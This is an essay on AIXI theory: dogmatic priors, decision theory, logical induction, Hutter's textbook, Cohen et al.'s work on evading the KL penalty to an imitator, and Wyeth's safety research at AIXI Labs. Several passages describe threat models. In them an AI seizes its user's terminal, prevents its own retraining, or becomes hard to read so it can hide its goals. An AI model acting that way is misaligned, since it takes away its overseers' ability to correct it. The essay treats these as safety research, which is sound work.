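$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu_\pi + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

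The new mixture $\xi'$ still gives every environment in the class a positive weight, so it is a valid universal mixture. Leike and Hutter call the prior behind it dogmatic, because AIXI follows $\pi$ like an ideology to avoid permanent punishment.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the agent expects a value of 0.2 from pressing left forever. The weights are 10/11 and 1/11 when rescaled to sum to 1.

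| Hypothesis | Probability | Value of following $\pi$ | Value of deviating, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu_\pi$ | 0.91 | 0.2 | 0 |
| $\xi$ | 0.09 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.2 | 0.09 |

The agent presses left, even if pressing right would give it full reward forever. In general, AIXI with this prior follows $\pi$ whenever it expects $\pi$ to earn more than a small threshold $\varepsilon$.

Experience doesn't help, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions about everything the agent sees while it follows $\pi$. After a million presses of the left button, the odds are still ten to one. The agent in the earlier two-button example explored because what it learned from one press could improve its next choice. Here the agent believes that a single experiment will probably lose it all future reward, so it never tries one.

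The policy $\pi$ can be quite bad. If an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, then AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior will earn an average of 1/3 per bit, compared with 1/2 for guessing at random.

For an agent with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior". If the agent lives for ten steps, every program on their modified computer begins with ten extra bits that determine when the program swaps the agent's two actions. All combinations of these bits are equally likely, so under this prior the agent's actions don't affect its expected reward, and every policy is optimal.

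No accepted definition of a natural universal computer rules out such priors, although Leike and Hutter agree that the computers behind them are unnatural. Markus Müller looked for a definition in 2010 by asking how easily universal computers can simulate each other, but found that his method did not produce one. Requiring the new computer to run the old one's programs with little overhead would not rule out these priors either. In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the overhead is at most about five bits. Five bits would raise Solomonoff's bound on a predictor's total squared error by less than 2, but the same change can make AIXI press the wrong button forever.

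A designer could in principle use a dogmatic prior to hold an agent to a policy known to be safe. The agent would then be only about as capable as that policy, which removes most of the reason for building it.

### What is left of AIXI's optimality

The result undermines several earlier claims that AIXI is optimal. AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but only if the measure uses the same prior as the agent. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press left. We can choose a prior for the measure that gives 99.9% of the weight to a world where pressing left first leads to a reward of 0 forever and pressing right first leads to a reward of 1 forever, and spreads the rest over all environments as usual. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts by pressing right scores at least 0.999. With another prior, doing nothing scores almost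 as high as any policy can.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every other policy is Pareto optimal too. Take any policy $\pi$ and a rival that at some point acts differently. Some environment in the class gives full reward forever for doing what $\pi$ does at that point and nothing for doing what the rival does. No rival can therefore do as well as $\pi$ in every environment, even if $\pi$ always takes the same action.

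Orseau had already shown, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), that AIXI can also remain suboptimal in the long run. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's remaining optimality properties are all either trivial or dependent on the prior. They regard AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence but allow that it may still serve as a gold standard.

Two positive results still hold. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, so the agent that gets a third of its bits right will learn that it earns 1/3. Agents like AIXI also approach optimal behaviour in environments where only the latest observation matters and no mistake is permanent, provided they look further ahead as time passes.

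The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its own beliefs. Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and the average gap between its value and the best possible value tends to zero whichever universal computer defines the prior. But Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They also doubt that the standard BayesExp meets is a good one, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap, where it may then do as well as any trapped agent could.

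Catt's thesis reports a stronger result, from work with Michael Cohen and others. Under an assumption about the true environment, any agent that is sure to become optimal in the long run will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated, because it has to keep trying things. The same work describes an agent called Mentee that explores only by following a human mentor. It asks for help less often over time and eventually does better than the mentor. In simulated grids containing traps, Mentee outperformed the agents with the stronger guarantee, which often fell into the traps. So a designer who doesn't trust the prior can make an agent that doesn't depend on it, but the agent will either be less safe or rely on a competent human.

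Wyeth reports that the textbook is less optimistic about convergence guarantees than Hutter's 2004 monograph, and he attributes this to the textbook being written after the 2015 paper. The draft opening chapter supports him. It describes some of AIXI's desirable properties as trivial or highly dependent on the prior, attributes this to a lack of exploration, and discusses knowledge-seeking agents as a way to explore more. Hutter and colleagues nevertheless call AIXI "optimal" and "the theoretical gold standard" in the book's abstract, without mentioning the prior.

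The verdict on the criticism of the prior is "partly incorporated". The book probably incorporates it fully, because Hutter and colleagues devote chapter 8 to optimality and could hardly cover that subject without these theorems. However, no reader's account confirms that the book includes the dogmatic prior itself.

### How hard AIXI is to compute

Wyeth also reports that the book draws on Leike's work to discuss AIXI's computability level, which measures how far a problem is beyond what ordinary programs can solve.

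- At level $\Delta^0_1$, a program gives the right answer and stops.
- At level $\Delta^0_2$, the answer is only computable in the limit.
- At level $\Delta^0_3$, a program that computes its answer in the limit also needs a device that can tell whether any given program will halt.

Exact AIXI is at or below level $\Delta^0_3$, while the version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is at $\Delta^0_2$. The margin matters because no ordinary program can reliably recognize an exact tie between actions. These levels apply to the recursive definition of value, which adds the reward at each step to the value of what follows. An older definition counts only histories that reach the last step, which makes the agent harder to compute. Catt calls the recursive definition objectively superior.

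AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI with the limits $l$ and $t$, selects among candidate programs instead of just running AIXI for a shorter time. Each candidate outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. Before the run begins, AIXItl searches for a proof that each candidate never overestimates its reward, and discards those for which it finds none. At every step, it runs the remaining programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

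*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* claims that AIXItl is effectively more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits. Its computation time is of the order of $t\cdot 2^l$. With $l = 100$ and $t = 1000$, a machine that performs $10^{18}$ operations per second would need about 40 million years for each action. The draft opening chapter gives the time as $O(t)$, which holds only if $l$ stays fixed.

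The practical approximations in the book shrink the class of environments instead. The agent in chapter 12 uses context tree weighting, which considers environments where the next bit depends on a limited number of recent bits. Each hypothesis is a binary tree that determines which of those bits matter. With at most five recent bits, there are 458,330 such trees, but the algorithm averages over all of them exactly by updating six nodes for each new bit.

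The draft also covers "compress and control", which estimates the value of actions directly, without building a model of the environment. According to the draft's cross-references, this method is in the chapter that became "Computational Aspects" in the printed chapter list, although the chapter numbering changed around that point. I could not check whether that chapter also contains AIXItl.

### Being unsure of what already follows

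These approximations address the complaint that AIXI cannot run, but not MIRI's complaint about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. Someone who knows the definition of π has all the information needed to work out a digit extremely far along in its expansion, but has no idea whether that digit is even. A sensible person would assign a probability of about one half that the digit is even, which standard probability theory doesn't allow.

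Limited computing time doesn't produce this kind of uncertainty by itself. Suppose an agent can pay 0.4 to play a game that returns 1 if some distant digit of π is even and 0 otherwise. The correct model of the game includes a program that calculates the digit. A time-limited agent stops that program before it produces an answer, and then treats it as a hypothesis that predicted nothing, not as one that assigns probability one half to an even digit. The agent's forecast then comes from the faster programs that remain.

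One of those might treat the game as a coin flip. After a hundred rounds with different digits, the agent would find that about half of them pay, and would rightly keep playing. So forecasts of percepts can still be good under a time limit when there are many similar cases to learn from.

The agent lacks a belief about the digit itself that fits with its other beliefs. If a partial calculation shows that the digit is not 0, 2, 4 or 6, the probability that it is even should fall from 1/2 to 1/6, because 8 is the only even digit among the six that remain. Cutting programs short does not make an agent draw this conclusion. A theory of logical uncertainty has to define what makes beliefs reasonable when the reasoner hasn't finished thinking, and reducing $t$ does not define this.

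### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction, the theory by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues mentioned earlier in connection with trust in successors, is a standard of this kind. Their 2016 paper gives an algorithm that revises its probabilities as it computes. A forum guide to the paper, *logical induction incomplete*, points out that mathematicians have intuitions about statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Logical induction gives such intuitions a precise form.

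The probabilities behave like prices in a market. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true and 0 if false, so a price of 0.7 represents a probability of 70%. Programs called traders buy and sell these shares. The prices satisfy the criterion if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while its possible losses stay limited.

Suppose the market kept pricing statements of the form "this distant digit of π is even" at 0.7. A trader could sell one share in each for 0.7 and pay out 1 about half the time. It would make an average profit of 0.2 per share and could keep doing so forever. The criterion rules this out, so the prices have to approach 0.5 unless some fast program can find a pattern in the digits. When the algorithm calculates a digit, the price of the statement about it moves towards 0 or 1.

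The algorithm keeps such traders from winning by going through a growing list of them and setting each day's prices so that their combined trades can gain almost nothing. It is computable, unlike AIXI, but far too slow to use. Its guarantees concern the long run, so we can't use them to judge how good a particular probability is on a given day.

The verdict on logical uncertainty is "unverified", but the book seems likely to omit it. Hutter and colleagues don't mention the problem or logical induction in the abstract or keywords, nor does Catt in his version of the draft opening chapter, nor Wyeth in his account of the book. The subject would fit in a chapter on computation, though, and it is one of the few areas where MIRI has a definite mathematical result that such a chapter could use.

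### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory raises a different difficulty, which would remain even for an agent that could compute everything. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take either the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

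Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, conditional on the agent taking it. An agent that takes only the closed box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent that takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The evidential agent therefore takes one box, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

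Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action only by what it would cause. The closed box is already full or empty, and the agent cannot change that. If the probability that it is full is $p$, taking only the closed box has an expected value of $p$ × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. The causal agent therefore takes both, and usually finds the closed box empty.

Evidential theory looks worse in a case about the parasite that causes toxoplasmosis. Suppose the parasite makes people fond of cats, but petting a cat is harmless. Petting is worth 1 and being ill is worth −10. People who pet cats have a 30% chance of being ill, compared with 10% for people who don't. The evidential agent values petting at 1 − 3 = −2 and abstaining at −1, so it avoids the cat. The causal agent pets the cat, because avoiding it would not make illness less likely.

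AIXI's choice in Newcomb's problem depends on when it sees the money. In its hypotheses, a percept can depend on earlier actions but not on later ones, a condition that Leike and Hutter include in their definition of an environment. If the closed box stays closed until the agent has chosen, a simple program can give a reward of a million for taking one box and a thousand for taking both. AIXI could learn this rule from repeated play and would then take one box, just as it would if someone filled the box after its choice.

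If both boxes are transparent, the agent sees the money before it acts, and in a single round no hypothesis in its class can make what it sees depend on its later choice. Under the ordinary rules it would take both boxes. A good predictor would have foreseen this and left the second box empty.

### Decisions over many steps

Newcomb's problem involves one choice, whereas AIXI acts many times. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), Everitt, Leike and Hutter asked how the two theories should apply to an agent that alternates between acting and receiving percepts and is part of its environment. They found one natural extension of causal theory and two of evidential theory. All three average over future percepts, but they use different probabilities.

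| Theory | Probability of the next percept |
|---|---|
| Causal | $\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t},\mathrm{do}(a_t))$ |
| Action-evidential | $\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ |
| Policy-evidential | $\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t,\pi)$ |

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a_t)$ means that something outside the system sets the action, so the action carries no information about what caused it. The action-evidential agent treats its current action as evidence about the world, and the policy-evidential agent also treats its plan $\pi$ for all later steps as evidence. Causal decision theory doesn't have separate action and policy versions, because setting a later action from outside cannot change the probability of an earlier percept. All three agree in AIXI's dualistic setting, because the policy there is linked to the environment only through the actions.

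The two evidential theories differ on a version of Newcomb's problem spread over two days. On Monday the agent opens a box and keeps what is inside. On Tuesday it can take or leave a $1,000 note. The predictor put $1 million in the box if it expected the agent to leave the note. On Monday, the policy-evidential agent values a plan to leave the note at $990,000 and a plan to take it at $11,000, so it plans to leave it. The action-evidential agent does not count its plan for Tuesday as evidence about Monday's box.

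On Tuesday, both agents take the note. The box is already open, so leaving the note can't be evidence of a better outcome and costs $1,000. By taking it, the policy-evidential agent abandons its own plan, as the predictor will usually have foreseen.

An updateless agent would do better here. It picks the best plan by its original beliefs and sticks to it whatever it later sees, so it leaves the note and averages $990,000. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017, has a similar effect. The agent thinks of itself as choosing the output of a decision procedure, and a good predictor must somehow have worked out that same output. The agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and leaves the note on Tuesday. It also pets the cat, because the parasite doesn't run a copy of its reasoning.

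The 2018 review that Hutter co-wrote praised functional decision theory, so he knew MIRI's proposal as well as the problem. The theory is still incomplete because the agent has to work out what would happen if its procedure gave a different output from the one it actually gives, and nobody has a general account of how to do this.

Wyeth has since pursued two of these ideas. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), he combines action-evidential theory with a form of Solomonoff induction whose hypotheses can consult a reflective oracle. Like joint AIXI, this agent treats its actions as evidence, but its hypotheses are powerful enough to include the agent itself. In another 2025 post, he uses updateless decision theory to examine the requirement that an agent be consistent over time, and argues that, taken to the extreme, this requirement can conflict with learning.

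The dogmatic prior shows why that tension matters. AIXI is trapped because, under that prior, it has no reason to gather the evidence that would correct the prior. An updateless agent could see that evidence and still follow a plan it chose beforehand.

The verdict on decision theory is also "unverified". The book's keywords include "sequential decision theory", but in this field the phrase normally means planning over several steps, not the dispute between causal and evidential theories. Catt does not mention Newcomb's problem in his version of the draft opening chapter. It is less certain that the book omits this subject than that it omits logical uncertainty, because Hutter had written a paper on it in UAI notation, and a short account of it would fit in chapter 15 or 16.

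## What the book suggests about current research priorities

The book's chapter list shows what Hutter and colleagues think students should learn, which is not necessarily what they think is worth researching. Three of the sixteen chapters cover prediction, four cover single agents, and three cover approximation and computation. Interactions between agents, feature reinforcement learning, safety and philosophy get one chapter each. The other two are an introduction and the mathematical background.

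This count is rough. Chapters 4 and 5 cover context tree weighting, the algorithm that the agent in chapter 12 uses to predict, so they could count as approximation, which would leave one chapter on prediction and five on approximation. Some material that matters for safety is probably also outside chapter 15, such as the section on the grain of truth problem.

Even exact page counts would be weak evidence of research priorities, because textbooks collect settled results. Context tree weighting has an algorithm, proofs and experiments, which can fill two chapters. Ontology identification has a good example about diamonds but no solution, so an author who considered it the most important problem in the field might still give it only a page. Hutter may have a stricter standard than most for what to include. In the keynote transcribed in *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*,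 he said that something may be wrong if people cannot put a scientific subject into equations. That standard could explain why the book leaves out ontology identification, but not why it leaves out the Löbian obstacle or logical induction, which are mathematical.

The book also reflects its authors' teaching and earlier work. According to *New intro textbook on AIXI*, it draws partly on many years of courses, and students must understand prediction before they can understand AIXI, whatever their teachers currently find most interesting. A whole part of the book covers feature reinforcement learning, a method Hutter himself introduced in 2009.

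Comparing the book with the 2004 monograph is more informative, because Hutter wrote that book too and it covers the same theory. No chapter of the monograph had safety in its title, but one chapter of the 2024 book does. Safety has become a recognized part of the subject, although we can't tell from this how highly the authors rank it.

Hutter's later talks show that a single document can give a misleading picture of his research priorities. *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter* lists a talk from November 2024 called "ASI Safety via AIXI". A year later, AIML (2025), a machine learning institute in Adelaide, published the abstract of another of his talks, which covers optimality, variants of AIXI, feature reinforcement learning and approximations, but doesn't mention safety. According to the abstract, the theory also reduces all conceptual problems of AI to purely computational ones. MIRI's researchers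 would reject this, since they think some problems of embedded agents would remain even with unlimited computation.

### Wyeth's research programme

Cole Wyeth, whose account of the book supports several of the verdicts above, did not co-write it. He is a doctoral student supervised by Ming Li and advised by Hutter. In *AIXI Agent foundations*, he proposes making UAI a central paradigm for agent foundations, and his call for theorems about AIXI's alleged failures is part of that proposal. The 2025 results on joint AIXI came out of this programme.

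In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth wrote that any safety application of his work with Hutter on missing probability would come much later. By mid-2025, he thought AGI within a few years was less than 50% likely, but likely enough that he should publish safety research as quickly as possible. In three posts from 2026, he explains what he thinks that research should be about.

Agent foundations researchers commonly say that "we are confused about agency", and they often use this claim to argue for delaying advanced AI until the mathematics improves. In *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth says he is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong description. He compares agency to biological life, which has general principles such as evolution but also many different mechanisms. He thinks that economics, decision theory, learning theory and related fields already supply most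 of the concepts needed to understand agency. On this view, researchers interested in safety should work on narrower questions, such as how people could read the knowledge stored in a learning system, and what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

One commenter replied that the existing paradigm, expected utility maximization, has anomalies that point to a better one, much as anomalies in physics led to relativity. Wyeth sees no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computation. He considers AI safety an engineering problem, more like landing on the moon than discovering relativity. The commenter answered that, if safety is like the moon landing, research has only got about as far as the rocket equation.

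Another commenter pointed out that biologists had a large literature before Darwin too. This is a good objection to Wyeth's argument from existing work, because researchers can know a great deal about their field and still lack its most important idea. Wyeth did accept a narrower claim, that "we are confused about AI alignment".

If Wyeth is right, most of MIRI's broader puzzles can wait, and an introductory textbook loses little by omitting them. But students would miss the best clues to a better theory if his critics are right.

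### Why correction is the hard part

Wyeth develops the question about correction in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (2026). He starts with a thought experiment in which a machine scans a person's brain, runs the copy, and gives it extra time to think. The machine would share the person's preferences before it became more capable than the person, so giving a machine someone's preferences seems possible in principle. Nobody can make such a scan, so a machine would have to learn the preferences instead.

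Nobody can write a formula that picks out a particular person and specifies what it means to serve them. If designers define the user as whoever types at a certain terminal, the machine could seize the terminal and become its own user. Learning from a fixed set of examples, as a cat detector does, is also unlikely to be enough, because people want different things in different circumstances. Wyeth thinks the machine would have to act, observe the results and accept corrections. But a machine competent enough to learn this way may also be able to interfere with the corrections.

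Engineers normally correct a learning system's mistakes by deploying it, seeing what goes wrong and retraining it. This stops working if the system can prevent the retraining. Wyeth connects this with the traps that thorough explorers can fall into. Losing the ability to correct the system is such a trap for its designers, but the system may not treat it as one.

Many researchers hope to read an AI system's plans and intervene in time. Wyeth replies that a competent system with the wrong goals benefits from being hard to read, and that retraining it whenever it starts to hide something may select for systems that hide things better. One commenter thought there were several core problems rather than one. Wyeth's argument is still informal and does not yet meet the standard of proof he applies to AIXI's critics. He says he would have liked an equation for the trade-off between competence and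 safety.

### Between MIRI and machine learning

In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth places UAI about halfway between MIRI's thinking and that of machine learning researchers in how much access to an AI system's internals it assumes. A UAI theorist pictures a predictive model that nobody can read in detail, together with a planner that uses the predictions to pursue explicit goals. A pretrained language model fits the description of the predictive model quite well, because it is mostly opaque but outputs a probability for each possible next word. The planner is a worse fit for current systems, because reinforcement learning produces a policy without a visible planner. Wyeth therefore concedes that UAI may overestimate how much access designers will have.

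He also thinks that MIRI's objections about embeddedness may matter less than people expected, because AI systems are improving gradually. So far, AI has contributed to its own improvement mainly by speeding up software engineering, and he says the Löbian obstacle is not relevant in the expected way. This is a fair reply to anyone who pictures a lone program rewriting itself after proving the change safe. However, someone still has to decide whether to trust the successors that faster engineering produces, and Vingean reflection is the problem of how to decide that.

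A commenter objected that AIXI theory does not capture inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the goal its training was meant to give it. AIXI has its goal by definition. Wyeth answered that AIXI's beliefs can cause a similar problem. If a bad hypothesis has too much prior weight, AIXI could be permanently wrong about where its rewards come from, and it might then behave like a system that learned the wrong goal.

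Wyeth admits that results about AIXI will apply to real systems only in the limit, if at all, and only up to constant factors. This imprecision would probably ruin an attempt to give a machine exactly the right values. He therefore looks for guarantees that would hold despite it, such as a bound on the damage a system does while it keeps asking people what they want.

### AIXI Labs

Wyeth and his colleagues announced AIXI Labs in July 2026. In an undated job advertisement, AIXI Labs describes itself as a small non-profit in London with a core team of three: Wyeth as founder and executive director, Hutter as research director, and Aram Ebtekar as founding research scientist. Quarel and Catt, who wrote the textbook with Hutter, are not on the core team. Hutter's role suggests that he agrees with the organization's general direction, but he may not agree with everything in Wyeth's posts.

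In the book, Hutter and colleagues list a grant from the Australian Research Council, which funds academic research of all kinds. AIXI Labs has grants from the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute and from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving supports Wyeth. These newer funders pay for work on safety, so some of the change in emphasis since 2024 may reflect the available money.

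The organization has two main aims. The first is to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, which might support a pause in development. The organization promises to publish results that weaken this case, though it clearly expects most of its results to support it. The second aim is to develop safety measures for variants of AIXI and transfer them to agents based on language models, starting from Michael Cohen's work on cautious agents, such as those that defer to a mentor.

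AIXI Labs lists four examples of open questions about how closely powerful agents will come to resemble AIXI:

- How should we model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve?
- How do limits on computation and model size interact with the preference for simple hypotheses?
- How do ideal predictors turn the universal distribution, with its missing probability, into an ordinary probability distribution?
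- Are there better predictors than Solomonoff's that are still computable in the limit?

The first two are similar to MIRI's complaints about world-models and successors. The third already matters for an embedded agent, because the positive theorem about joint AIXI depends on normalization.

Wyeth provisionally holds that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning superintelligence, a view he calls a "modest stance". Textbook theories of reinforcement learning often rule out traps by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. AIXI's environments can contain traps, so the theory can at least represent the danger.

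The transfer to language models was still a plan in July 2026. According to the job advertisement, the new researcher would help build, almost from scratch, the organization's ability to run experiments. They would test whether language-model agents show risks that the theory predicts, such as deception or power-seeking, and report where the proposed safety measures fail.

### What the book foreshadowed

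A reader could have predicted some of the next two years' research from the book's chapter list. The chapter on several agents anticipated the 2025 work on the grain of truth problem and on agents that learn about others from themselves. The approximation of AIXI in chapter 12 has a possible successor in MC-AIXI-LLM, an idea from AIXI Labs. A commenter on the announcement described it as using a language model to propose the available actions and write programs that assign the rewards.

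A reader could not easily have predicted from the chapter list that embeddedness would become the subject of several papers in 2025, since no chapter title mentions it. The list would also have given too much weight to feature reinforcement learning, which AIXI Labs does not mention in its announcement. The attempt to turn MIRI's objections into theorems and the plan to test AIXI-inspired safety measures on language models both came after the book. With only one chapter on safety, the book gave little sign that one of its authors would soon direct research at an organization devoted to safety.

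### Does the theory apply to trained systems?

The value of this research depends heavily on whether real AI systems resemble AIXI. Supporters have much better evidence for their claim about prediction than for their claim about agents.

The claim about prediction is that language models approximate Solomonoff's universal predictor. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, including Hutter and Catt, tested how well language models compress data. Better prediction allows better compression, because an ideal code uses fewer bits for symbols the model thought more likely, such as one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for 1/8. Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%. The standard image format PNG compressed the patches to 58.5%, and the standard audio format FLAC compressed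 the speech to 30.3%.

A text model that predicts images and sound this well has clearly learned something general. But these figures don't include the size of the model. At two bytes each, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, while each dataset was one gigabyte. Solomonoff's predictor gives less weight to longer programs, so good compression by such a large model is only weak evidence that the model resembles that predictor.

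Other experiments test the resemblance more directly. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, again including Hutter and Catt, trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs. Larger networks predicted better, and some of what they learned carried over to other tasks. In 2025, Peter Bloem found that similar training also helps a network learn to predict real text. Wyeth predicted that ordinary language models would predict such program output reasonably well without extra training, and reported that they apparently do. He called the overall evidence "very loose". It shows that networks can learn to predict somewhat as Solomonoff's predictor does, but it doesn't cover how an agent chooses actions.

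The claim about agents is that they become more like AIXI as they grow more capable and pursue longer tasks. Wyeth argues that developers will increasingly reward systems during long tasks and update them as they work, which favours systems that plan to maximize reward. The critic who commented on the AIXI Labs announcement says that one can in theory define a sequence of agents that approaches AIXI, but sees little reason to believe that the systems developers actually train form such a sequence, given how developers use reward as a signal.

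Critics of agent foundations as a whole complain that idealized models have produced few testable predictions. One compared the field, which studies extremely intelligent agents, to string theory, which studies particles at extreme energies. A researcher in the field replied that most of its work doesn't use idealized superintelligence. That may be true of the field, but UAI does use it, so the reply doesn't defend UAI. Wyeth has acknowledged that his earlier view of the limitations of language models mostly failed to produce correct predictions.

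The best counterexample is in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025), by Michael Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Developers often penalize a system during reinforcement learning for drifting away from a model that imitates human behaviour. If the imitator is a mixture of hypotheses and gives a weight of $2^{-20}$ to some policy that no human would follow, the system can follow that policy forever and the total penalty will never exceed 20 bits. If the developers tolerate a drift of 0.01 bits per word, they allow 20 bits over 2,000 words, so the system can follow the policy for any output at least that long and stay within the limit.

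Cohen and colleagues used algorithmic information theory to show that an imitator may allow such policies in unfamiliar situations, where it can't reliably predict what a human would do. They then trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, although current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. In this case, at least, the theory helped identify a possible weakness in a method that developers use.

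The critic of AIXI Labs proposed a test of Wyeth's view that the danger can emerge from methods that seem to work. Researchers would build a series of increasingly capable agents, starting with systems like today's, each better than the last at working out what people want. If a later agent suddenly stopped responding to people's signals and pursued reward as AIXI does, that would support Wyeth's view.
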